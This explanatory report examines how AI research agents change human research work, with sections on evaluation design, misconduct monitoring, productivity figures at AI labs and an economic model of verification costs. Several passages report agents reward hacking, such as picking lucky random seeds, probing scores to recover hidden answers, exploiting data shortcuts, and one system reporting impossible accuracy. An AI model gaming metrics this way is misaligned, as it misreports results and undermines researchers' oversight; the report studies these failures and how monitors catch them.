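# How human research roles change when AI systems conduct research: evaluation design, misconduct detection and method review

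## What does it mean for an AI system to conduct research?

In automated research, an AI system rather than a person decides what to try next. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of the field by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), uses a broad definition, under which a system qualifies if it carries out at least one stage of a research project and chooses its own next action within that stage. A chatbot that answers one question at a time does not qualify, because a person directs every step. The best-documented systems work on computational problems, especially in machine learning, where programs learn from data. Machine-learning experiments consist entirely of code and data, so a system that can write and run code can conduct them without a laboratory.

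AI systems that conduct research are AI agents, AI models that work toward a goal over many steps using tools such as a code editor, web search or a cluster of computers for training other models. An automated researcher is an agent, or a team of them, that proposes ideas, runs experiments and reports findings.

### From single papers to teams of agents

Machines did research before language models existed. In 2004 the Robot Scientist project automated the cycle of hypothesis, experiment and interpretation in yeast genetics, and in 2009 its successor, Adam, became the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by itself, according to Ding and colleagues. Language models widened the range of subjects. In August 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced a system that goes from an idea to a finished manuscript. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports a cost of about $15 a paper and describes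 an automated reviewer that grades each manuscript by the guidelines of a machine-learning conference. A second version, introduced in 2025, no longer needed people to supply template code, and a conference workshop accepted its work. In April 2025 reviewers for an AI conference also accepted three of four papers by Carl, an agent from the Autoscience Institute, without knowing that the author was a machine, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*. People had contributed to Carl's papers to varying degrees. Acceptance was weak evidence that the work was sound. When Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues gave Sakana's second system deliberately noisy data, it sometimes reported 100 percent accuracy, which the noise made impossible.

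In 2026 teams of agents began to work for days at a time. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that nine agents had spent five days on an open problem in AI safety. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner put teams of five agents to work on ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Both studies came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. In October, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) described Sakana's third system in *The Agentic Scientist*. They built it to run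 either alone or with a scientist directing it, and a paper that people wrote with its help was accepted at a conference on artificial life.

### An agent with one number to raise

Suppose a company has a spam classifier, a program that sorts messages into spam and not spam. It gets 90 percent right on 1,000 messages that people have labelled, and a researcher tells an AI agent to raise that figure. The labelled messages and the rule for counting correct answers make up an evaluation, a test the researcher uses to decide whether one version of the classifier is better than another. The resulting score, here the accuracy, is the metric. It stands in for what the researcher wants, a classifier that works on next month's mail.

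The agent changes the training code, retrains the filter and checks its accuracy. If accuracy went up, it keeps the change, and otherwise it tries something else. Researchers call this hill-climbing, and agents are very good at it. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up a piece of training code as much as it can while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speedup of about 3 times for the company's May 2025 model and about 52 times for its April 2026 model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

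A filter's score can rise even when the filter hasn't improved. Suppose an AI agent produces 100 versions of an email filter and tests them on 1,000 messages. The versions are all equally good on email in general, and a typical one scores 90 percent, but chance affects which of the 1,000 messages each version gets right, so the scores vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of the 100 will score about 92.5 percent, because the largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the agent keeps that version, it can report a gain of 2.5 points that is due only to chance.

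The usual protection is a held-out test, in which the researcher scores the chosen filter on a second set of messages that the agent never sees while it works. Luck with the first 1,000 messages doesn't carry over to the second set, so the score drops back to about 90.

Picking the luckiest of many identical attempts is a mild case of reward hacking, which means raising the metric without doing what the metric was meant to measure. A more blatant case would be an agent copying the correct labels from a file it found. Wen and colleagues saw their agents do versions of both. The agents selected lucky random seeds (the arbitrary starting numbers of a training run) and worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. A shortcut in the data is harder to catch. If all the spam in the company's collection happened to pass through one mail server, the filter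 could learn to recognize only the server's name. Held-out messages from the same collection would share the flaw, so the filter would pass both tests and fail on real mail. Wen and colleagues' agents also found shortcuts of this kind in mathematics and coding data, and these worked even on test data from a different source or of a different difficulty.

The term "misconduct by an agent" covers reward hacking, breaking the rules of a study and misreporting what the agent did. It does not imply that the agent acted with intent.

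### Which stages agents carry out

Raising a number is only part of a research project. The whole runs through seven stages, which the spam filter can illustrate.

| Stage | In the spam example |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Deciding that accuracy deserves the effort, and not speed or privacy |
| Proposing a method | Suggesting that the filter look at a sender's past messages too |
| Running it | Writing the code, training the filter, fixing crashes |
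| Scoring it | Building the test and counting correct answers |
| Interpreting the result | Finding out whether the past messages caused the gain |
| Writing it up | Reporting the method, the result and the failed attempts |
| Defending it | Answering a sceptic who asks why the filter blocks invoices |

Agents now do most of the work between choosing a research question and interpreting the results. In the study by Chen and colleagues, each agent searched the literature, ranked a few candidate methods, wrote a short paper on its first choice, trained a model with that method and submitted the model for scoring. It repeated this cycle for up to two days. Agents also do some of the interpretation. Once Sakana's newest system has a winning program, its agents rerun the program with single components removed to see which one produced the gain, and a separate agent compares the claims in the draft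 paper with the data.

Choosing a direction, the first stage of research, has shifted least to AI systems. OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of coding agents into six stages, from choosing a direction to communicating findings. Agent use grew across the stages between January and August 2026, but researchers still rarely used agents for high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

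Scoring requires judgment in building the test, though not in counting correct answers. In both Anthropic studies, people chose the problem and set up the tests, but agents can also do the setup. With the system of Lange and colleagues, a researcher can write a brief in plain words. One agent then designs the experiment, another reviews the design, and a third writes the scoring programs. An automated judge compares these programs with the brief.

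The last of OpenAI's six phases is communicating the findings, and none covers defending them. Yet a scientific result can be challenged for as long as anyone relies on it, and agents are weakest at answering such challenges. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, argues that science accepts a person's account of how a result came about for social reasons: colleagues can ask follow-up questions, and a scientist who answers unreliably loses reputation or, at worst, a career. An agent will also answer questions, but its answers may not reflect how it reached the result, and it has nothing to lose. A person therefore has to take responsibility for the work. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) proposes judging any partnership between a researcher and an agent by whether it leaves the researcher better able to "understand, defend and revise the work".

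How far an agent can go alone also depends on the problem. The spam filter is an outcome-gradable problem, meaning that a program can score success automatically. Hard-to-supervise tasks have no clear scoring rule, and human judgment of them is prone to systematic error. Chen and colleagues give the example of how people could oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. Nearly all the striking results for automated researchers so far come from outcome-gradable problems.

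### What is left for people

In the spam example, the agent's score is not enough to show that the result is sound, so the researcher has three jobs. Evaluation design means building the test, which involves choosing the messages, keeping the labels out of the agent's reach, and making sure that no mail server reveals which messages are spam. Misconduct detection means finding out whether the agent cheated. The evidence is in the transcript, the full record of the agent's actions, outputs and any written reasoning. Transcripts are long, so researchers often have a monitor, a second AI model, read the transcript or the code and flag anything suspicious. Method review means judging a result by inspecting the code, data and steps that produced it, as well as its score or write-up. A reviewer who found a server's name in the filter's code would not need another test to see the problem. All three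 jobs are part of verification, the work of establishing that a result is sound, whether people or machines do it.

A growing number of researchers expect evaluation design, misconduct detection and method review to become the main human work in research. Wen and colleagues write that the bottleneck in AI safety research is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. Anthropic's summary of the same study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), concludes that any use of automated researchers will require evaluations that the agents cannot tamper with, and people who inspect both the results and the methods. Outside the company, Salatino, Scherp and colleagues describe a shift from the researcher as creator to the researcher as curator in *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). They consider this shift a danger because people may remain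 responsible for work that they no longer understand.

The thesis is a prediction that people will spend their research hours on checking. It could turn out wrong if people also keep other research work, or if AI systems take over the checking too.

On the first view, people still choose the questions and supply the ideas. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026), a paper about the protocols that keep networks of computers in agreement, leaves people three responsibilities: defining which problems are worth solving, contributing new abstractions and hypotheses, and reviewing the agents' output. Lange and colleagues built human steering into their system because agents left to themselves have what they call a limited "ideation radius" and pursue whichever improvement is nearest. METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in 2026. According to an Anthropic co-founder's summary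 in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

The human role in choosing questions may not change in the same way as the role in proposing ideas, though. Chen and colleagues gave some agents an experienced researcher's idea to start from, and those agents did no better than agents that picked their own. This is evidence against a lasting human role in proposing methods, at least where a good test exists. It isn't evidence about choosing the question, because people had already chosen it and built the tests before any agent started. Anthropic locates the human advantage, "for now", in research taste, which it takes to include the sense of which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. Knowing which results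 to trust is verification, so this view overlaps with the thesis.

On the opposite view, AI takes over the checking as well, and it already does some of it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that a monitoring system at Anthropic flags roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of them reach a person. Researchers may not keep their advantage in taste either. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point, and had another model, which could see how things ended, judge whether the person or the AI had the better next step. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64 percent. These results show the models improving quickly, but they cannot show that models have better judgment than researchers overall,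 because the sample contains only moments when the person chose badly.

If this view is right, people could keep their formal authority but be unable to use it. According to *Atria Dawn* (2026), each decision that researchers make about AI development now rests on a longer chain of agent work than one person can inspect closely. The paper adds that people can ask only for what their own knowledge suggests, and so may end up as reviewers "who can only say 'yes'". An automated checker still makes mistakes, and someone has to know how often. The 50 transcripts a week that reach a person cannot show this by themselves, because they can reveal false alarms but will not include misconduct that the checker failed to flag.

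## How has the work of researchers changed so far?

The prediction that people will spend their research hours on checking is about time, but most published figures measure either AI's share of output, such as the share of a company's code that it writes, or whether a person or an agent chooses what to do next. Hours, output and decisions can change independently, so a jump in AI's output doesn't by itself show a change in how people spend their time.

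Take a researcher with a 40-hour week who writes ten programs, at three hours each, and has ten hours for everything else, checking included. An agent could change that week in two quite different ways:

| | Programs by the researcher | Programs by the agent | Agent's share of output | Hours spent writing | Hours for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 10 | 0 | 0% | 30 | 10 |
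| Agent adds programs | 10 | 90 | 90% | 30 | 10 |
| Agent replaces the researcher's programs | 1 | 9 | 90% | 3 | 37 |

The agent's 90 percent share of the programs could be extra output, which leaves the researcher's week unchanged, or it could replace the researcher's own programming, which frees 27 hours. The 90 percent figure doesn't show which is happening, or whether any freed hours go to reading the agent's code, thinking up experiments or sitting in meetings. Answering that requires records of how researchers spend their time.

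### The disavowed study of materials scientists

One famous paper appeared to show the predicted shift toward checking in a working laboratory. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* as a preprint, a paper not yet peer reviewed. It described a US company with more than 1,000 researchers that had introduced an AI tool to propose new materials. Teams with the tool supposedly produced 44 percent more materials, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. The paper also reported that the scientists now spent less of their time generating ideas and more of it judging the tool's suggestions.

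The paper spread quickly. Futurism reports that The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic all covered it. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists documents on the case, including a March 2025 report by the US Congressional Research Service on how generative AI is changing work. MIT had already begun a confidential review in early February, after two of its economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, raised concerns. The paper thanks both in a footnote.

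On May 16, 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It asked the preprint server to mark the paper as withdrawn. The author had left MIT. Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion.

MIT cited student privacy in not publishing what it had found wrong with the data, so readers can't tell which parts of the paper, if any, are sound. Many people had taken its measurement of scientists' time shifting from inventing to judging as settling the matter. The shift may still be real, but that measurement can no longer be used as evidence for it, and the remaining field evidence consists of companies' internal records, surveys and interviews. Acemoglu and Autor noted that the literature on AI and science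 already discussed the paper extensively, so when an article mentions this shift, it is worth checking where the claim came from.

### How much of the output comes from AI

The most detailed figures on output come from Anthropic. In September 2026, the company proposed regular reports on how much of its AI research and development is done by AI, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rates tasks on a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. The scale runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human in the loop). At level 3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Epoch calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

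Mint reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, but none had reached level 5. Most of the rise came after March, when Claude's share was 1 percent, according to a Reuters story in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

Anthropic drew these numbers from Slack messages and other internal documents. Researchers sampled 20 percent of activities each week in July, and an agent built on Claude sorted 15,000 tasks, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*. Claude therefore rated its own contribution, using only what staff had written down. The line between "close direction" and "supervision" is also a matter of judgment, and much of the work is near it, with about 64 percent of the total at level 3. If the rater had wrongly promoted one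 in ten of the tasks that belong at level 3, the true figure for level 4 would be about 19 percent, not 26. An error of that size would not account for level 4's rise from under 1 percent, provided that the rater applied the same standard all year.

A person supervises every task at level 4, so the growth from 1 to 26 percent means that staff now supervise many tasks they used to do themselves or direct closely. The measure does not include how long the supervision takes, which could be anything from a glance to a day.

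TecnoAndroid also reports that Anthropic compared the work with a basket of tasks from January 2026 and found no increase in entirely new tasks for people. If agents were creating new kinds of human job, such as auditing agents, this comparison might have detected them. But the result is only weak evidence against a shift toward checking, because people reviewed code and designed tests long before January, and both could take up far more of the week without counting as new.

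The figures for code are larger still and harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives the June share as 80 percent. Around the same time, Anthropic reported that its engineers shipped on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If both June figures count the same code, the 20 percent that Claude did not write was still 1.6 times what an engineer used to ship in total. Claude's share alone therefore doesn't show that engineers write less code than before, although Anthropic's description of their work suggests that they do.

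More code does not necessarily mean more research, either. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into its products, but that it did not believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

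### What the companies know about hours

OpenAI comes closer to measuring time, but it mostly measures the agents' time. It reports that in mid-August 2026 its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every eight-hour day of human work, up from less than one before June. It does not break down what people do in their workdays. It also counts everyone in the research organization as a "researcher", including project managers and people who build infrastructure.

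The same data give some idea of how often people step in. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This figure doesn't account for how long each intervention took, so a one-line correction counts the same as an afternoon of debugging. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

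OpenAI describes one case of people's time moving from one activity to another, and it doesn't fit the prediction, because the time went into building. Several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped the sessions altogether. Its members used the time to improve other systems, though this is an anecdote about a single team.

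Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. The average covers all kinds of users, most of whom may never do research, and it doesn't separate the time spent giving instructions, reading the output and fixing it.

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 in depth. Staff described Claude as a constant collaborator whose work they actively supervised and validated, especially when the stakes were high. They said they delegated tasks that were boring, low-stakes or easy to check, and kept most of the work that called for design or taste. This matters for the prediction because people who delegate tasks that are quick to check will not spend long checking them. Their checking time should grow mainly when they begin to delegate work that is hard to check. The interviews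 suggest that staff were moving in that direction, starting with simple tasks and delegating more complex ones as their trust grew.

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* could measure such a change only roughly. Staff had to recall what percentage of their work had involved AI twelve months earlier and choose from bands of 20 points, so someone who went from 41 to 59 percent would tick the same band both times. Work that "involved" AI could also be writing, checking or anything else. METR made a related criticism of a different staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. METR thought the results provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options too coarse, and partly because its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

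A time diary, in which people log what they are doing at set or random times during the day, would avoid most recall errors, but none of these companies has reported using one.

### Who makes the decisions

The evidence on this question is broader, and it agrees fairly well across two companies. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person makes most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knows about the subject, the more work Claude does per instruction. Experts therefore delegate more of the execution than novices do, which suggests that people delegate more than just the work they can't do themselves.

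These sessions come from people in every major occupation, so they describe researchers only in part. The OpenAI data do cover a research organization, but the finding that agents there do little high-level planning is based on a count of the text they produce, which is a poor measure of planning. A decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines, so agents could have real influence over decisions even if planning looks tiny by this count. OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities is more direct evidence, though it is the company's own account.

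Even a reliable figure for the decisions people make would not show how many hours they spend on the research. A person can take one minute to approve a plan that keeps an agent busy for a week, and so make every decision while checking almost none of the work.

### Researchers outside the AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI are unusual workplaces because they have the newest models and the staff who build them. Most researchers had adopted AI much less by early 2026. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a February and March survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, of whom 81 percent had tried AI in their research but only 20 percent used a coding agent more than once a week. Regular use ranged from 39 percent of economists to 4 percent of education researchers. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used agents regularly, more than twice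 the share of tenured professors.

The sample probably overstates adoption, because Anthropic recruited people for a study that offered them access to paid Claude accounts. But the question covered only agents that run in a command line, so it missed people who used agents only through desktop apps. Both the tools and how people use them have changed a lot since March.

In the survey, 97 percent of researchers who used agents had AI write code for data analysis. Over six months, agent users posted about half a working paper more than other researchers in the same discipline and at the same career stage, or roughly 75 percent more. They also started about 10 percent more empirical projects, but they did not submit more papers to journals. This may be because agents were new and papers take time to reach a journal. Work may also be piling up at the checking stage, where someone has to make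 sure that a quick analysis would survive peer review, but the survey can't support that explanation over simpler ones. Early adopters may also have been more productive before they used agents. Anthropic is running a randomized experiment that gives some researchers access to Claude Code, which should separate the tool's effect from differences between the people who choose to use it. The published results so far count papers and projects but don't measure their quality or the hours spent on them.

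Half of the respondents gave 8 or more out of 10 when asked whether AI makes social scientists less or more productive at writing publishable papers. But 70 percent were more hopeful about AI's effect on paper-writing than about its effect on social science as a whole.

Interviews give the best account of what researchers want to check, as distinct from what they have time to check. In November 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, published *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on conversations with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. Many wanted agents to do slow, repetitive work such as processing large datasets, writing code and documenting procedures. Several already checked AI-generated answers against the original publications, because they worried about subtle errors in confident prose and about tools that retrieve only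 the studies favouring a preferred hypothesis.

Besides a correct answer, participants in Ai2's study wanted to know which sources an agent had left out, whether it had followed the method they asked for, and which files it had opened. Ai2 groups their concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. It concludes that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on, how the agents operate and how to evaluate them. Some participants set their own limits on AI use. One early-career biologist, for example, limited it while still learning skills to pass on to future students.

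Ai2 interviewed seventeen scientists from a network it had built through earlier surveys, so the interviews cannot show how common any of these views is. Ai2 also did not measure how the scientists spent their weeks. The interviews do add useful detail about what checking an agent's work involves, which is much more than rereading its answer.

### Signs of growth in the checking itself

Method review shows the clearest signs of growth of any kind of checking. Anthropic's engineers now review code they would once have written themselves, and by June 2026 human code review had become a constraint on the company's output, according to The Next Web. But reading code is only one part of method review. A backlog can also form when reviewers work the same hours as before and the amount of code grows eightfold, so it doesn't show that they spend more time reviewing.

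Automated systems handle most of the volume in misconduct detection. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. A monitor screened their actions beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or some 21,000 that month, based on figures in The Business Times. A blocked action is not necessarily misconduct. A separate system flags transcripts afterwards, and only about 50 of these a week reach a person. If each took four hours to investigate, the total would be 200 hours a week, or five full-time jobs. People also have to build and test the monitors, and nobody has published how long that takes. The figures don't include an earlier month, so they can't show whether the human part is growing.

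There is almost no evidence on how evaluation design has changed. OpenAI mentions writing evaluations as a step in its research, but none of the six phases it uses to classify agent use is for building them. One phase covers writing code and assembling datasets, and another covers running evaluations. If a researcher used an agent to help design a test that agents could not cheat, that work would probably be counted mostly as writing code.

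## Why would human work move from producing results to checking them?

The argument starts with relative cost. Suppose that an AI agent costs $4 an hour to run and a researcher costs $150 an hour to employ. Four dollars buys 1.6 minutes of the researcher's time, so checking an hour of agent work costs more than the work itself if the check takes longer than that. Most checks do. If the researcher spends half an hour on the results of a ten-hour run, the run costs $40 and the check costs $75. The exact prices matter little, because even if the agent cost $40 an hour, the check would cost more than the hour of work once it took over 16 minutes.

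People may not pay for checking when it costs more than the errors it would prevent. Suppose one run in ten contains a serious error, and an error costs $1,000 to fix if nobody catches it early. A check that always catches the error saves $100 per run on average, which pays for 40 minutes of the researcher's time. If a proper check takes two hours, it is cheaper to skip it and accept the errors. So when agents are cheap, checking makes up most of the cost of any work that people check, but a lot of work may go unchecked.

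### Two costs for every task

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) turns this comparison into a model of the whole economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) The model places all tasks on a scale from 0 (easiest to automate) to 1 (hardest) and gives each task two costs.

The cost of automating a task is its position on the scale divided by automation capacity, which combines computing power with the knowledge available to AI systems. As capacity grows, every task becomes cheaper to automate. Agents take over a task once they can do it for less than the human wage.

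The cost to verify is the cost of having a person check the result:

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

The feedback delay is the time until the truth about a result comes out, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for an investment. The cost of a check is the checker's hourly wage times this delay, divided by their experience level because experts can often foresee how something will turn out. At $150 an hour and a delay of six hours, a check costs $900 at experience level 1 and $300 at level 3. But experts also charge more. If the level 3 checker earns $600 an hour, the check costs $1,200, so the faster checker is more expensive. Catalini and colleagues call this a "verification cost disease".

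The formula counts the time spent waiting for an outcome as well as the time spent reading. The stated reason is that whoever vouches for a result remains responsible for it until the truth comes out. That makes sense for a fund manager, but less for a scientist, who can publish a result as provisional and let others test it over the following years. The formula therefore probably overstates how hard research is to check when a question takes a long time to settle.

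People check a task if the cost is below the verification budget, which is the most that anyone will pay to be sure of the result. Together with the wage threshold for automation, this sorts tasks into four regimes. Catalini and colleagues write about the economy in general, but each regime has a counterpart in research:

| | People can afford to check the result | People can't afford to check the result |
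|---|---|---|
| **Agents are cheaper than people** | Safe Industrial Zone: speeding up training code that must still pass fixed correctness tests | Runaway Risk Zone: reporting on whether a training method will keep far more capable future models honest |
| **People are cheaper than agents** | Human Artisan Zone: getting a difficult protein to form crystals, which an X-ray image can confirm | Pure Tacit Zone: choosing which questions a field should spend the next decade on |

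The position of choosing questions in the table fits what Anthropic found with Claude, which could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still had large gaps when it had to choose goals. Tasks can move within the table. More computing power moves them from the bottom row to the top, and a loss of human experience moves them from left to right.

Catalini and colleagues use two summary numbers. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents do more cheaply than people, minus the share that people can afford to check. The verifiable share is the share of tasks that meet both conditions. Suppose a laboratory has ten tasks. Agents do seven of them more cheaply than people, people can afford to check five, and four meet both conditions. The measurability gap is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the verifiable share is 0.4.

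In this laboratory, agents do three tasks that nobody can afford to check, but the gap is only two. It is too small because the subtraction cancels one of those tasks against a task that people can check but agents can't yet do cheaply. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They say the real risk comes from automated tasks that nobody checks, and they use the gap as a rough gauge because they expect it to grow with that risk as automation spreads.

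### Does the gap have to widen?

Part of the answer follows from the definitions. With enough computing power, agents become cheaper than people at every task on the scale, but the verifiable share can never exceed the share of tasks that people can afford to check. If agents became cheaper at all ten of the laboratory's tasks, the verifiable share would rise from 0.4 to 0.5, while the number of unchecked tasks would rise from three to five. Further progress in AI would not improve either figure unless people also became better at checking.

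Catalini and colleagues go further and describe the gap as "structurally destined to widen". This claim depends on their assumptions that people do less hands-on work as agents improve, and that experience comes only from hands-on work or deliberate practice, so the supply of capable checkers shrinks. They also take wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and don't estimate any of these quantities from data. Their results include ways to narrow the gap: better tools for inspecting what agents do, more practice for people, and liability rules that make companies willing to spend more on checking. Whether the gap widens therefore depends on whether these measures narrow it faster than other changes widen it, which can't be determined from the model.

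The model also doesn't predict how researchers will spend their hours. Catalini and colleagues put steering agents and verifying their work into a single category of human time, and they fix the size of that category when they derive their results. The model therefore doesn't distinguish a researcher who stops coding to choose better questions from one who stops coding to audit agents. It implies that checking becomes scarce and valuable, but Catalini and colleagues expect companies to respond by skipping much of it, because a company keeps the gains from unchecked work while other people bear part of the losses. They call the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality, in which output passes every automated test but fails to do what people wanted. A shortage of checking could thus occur with people doing a great deal of it or hardly any.

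Catalini and colleagues discuss work by Agrawal and co-authors, who treat the ability to see where an improvement is possible as the human skill that AI complements. On that view, researchers would move toward choosing problems rather than checking results. Catalini and colleagues reply that agents will learn to spot opportunities too, and that human judgment doesn't scale. The second point is more convincing because it doesn't depend on forecasting what AI will be able to do. If a person needs 15 minutes to judge an hour of an agent's work, one person can keep up with four agents, and a hundred agents need 25 people, however good each person's judgment is.

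Restrepo, another economist whose work Catalini and colleagues discuss, expects AI eventually to do every task essential for growth. People would still earn wages, but only for work that growth doesn't depend on. Catalini and colleagues object that agents' output is worth less than it appears if nobody verifies it. The disagreement is over whether checking is itself an essential task that AI can take over.

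### How much a slow step holds back the rest

If people still have to do some of the checking, that limits how much agents can speed up research. Suppose a project takes 40 hours, including 8 hours of checking that only a person can do. If agents do the other 32 hours of work 12 times as fast, that work takes 2 hours and 40 minutes. The checking still takes 8 hours, so the whole project takes 10 hours and 40 minutes and is finished 3.75 times as fast as before.

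The general rule, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, is:

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

The overall speed-up is 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s), where h is the share of the work that stays human and s is the speed-up of the rest. With h = 0.2 and s = 12, this is 1 / (0.2 + 0.067), or 3.75. Even if the agents took no time, the eight hours of checking would remain, so the overall speed-up could never exceed 1/h, which is 5.

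In the same example, researchers might end up mostly checking, because checking takes 75 percent of the faster project, up from 20 percent of the original. A researcher who fills a 40-hour week with the faster projects goes from one project a week to nearly four, and from 8 hours of checking to 30. That increase happens only if there are more projects worth doing, each one needs as much checking as before, and the researcher does all of it rather than skimming the results to finish even more projects.

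A bottleneck of this kind can still leave room for a large speedup. Catalini and colleagues argue that even if AI automates 99 percent of execution, the remaining 1 percent of human oversight holds back growth, but by the formula, a human share of 1 percent allows research to go up to a hundred times as fast. The slow part also needn't be human. If a training run takes three weeks on the available computers, a researcher has to wait three weeks however good the agents are.

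Anthropic once made an estimate that implies a much tighter bottleneck. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the company thought its staff would have to become around 40 times more productive to double its overall progress, roughly ten times the gain it was then seeing. For a 40-fold speed-up to only double progress, almost half of the work would have to be unaffected by it. The post is very sceptical of this estimate and expects a 40-fold speed-up of labour to much more than double progress.

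### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment is the best available evidence on whether anything is holding back AI research in this way. From August 12 to October 29, METR examined Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the estimate was 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

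METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase in the rate of progress. If Anthropic went from one unit of progress a year to two, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez notes that the timing fits, because the acceleration seems to have begun around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time.

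Staff reported far larger gains. In informal polls on Slack, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This figure shouldn't be combined with METR's figure of 2 in the formula, which would make about 45 percent of the work a human bottleneck, because the two have different baselines. Staff compared themselves with a world without AI, while METR compared Anthropic with a period when its staff already used AI. Staff were also rating their work as a whole, which presumably includes whatever checking they do. If they were 12 times as productive, the slow part would have to lie outside their own work, for example in waiting for computers. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered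 with little effort and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, instead tried to estimate productivity from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output (Kwa, 2026). Under standard economic assumptions, and if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could get done. Others at METR disagreed. The calculation is itself an example of AI doing research work, since Claude checked the mathematics and no second person did.

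If progress did double while staff were at most 12 times as productive, doubling it required far less than the 40-fold productivity gain that Anthropic had thought necessary. The comparison is rough because of the baselines and because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration. Still, it favours the Redwood Research post's view that bottlenecks limit progress less than Anthropic had assumed.

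### How firm is the doubling?

Rodriguez describes a lower estimate of the speed-up, which the philosopher Toby Ord drew from the benchmark scores. One of the models, Claude Mythos, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR hadn't relied mainly on the scores, which were the part of its analysis that Anthropic had not redacted. METR reported that the redacted evidence had made it take the doubling more seriously.

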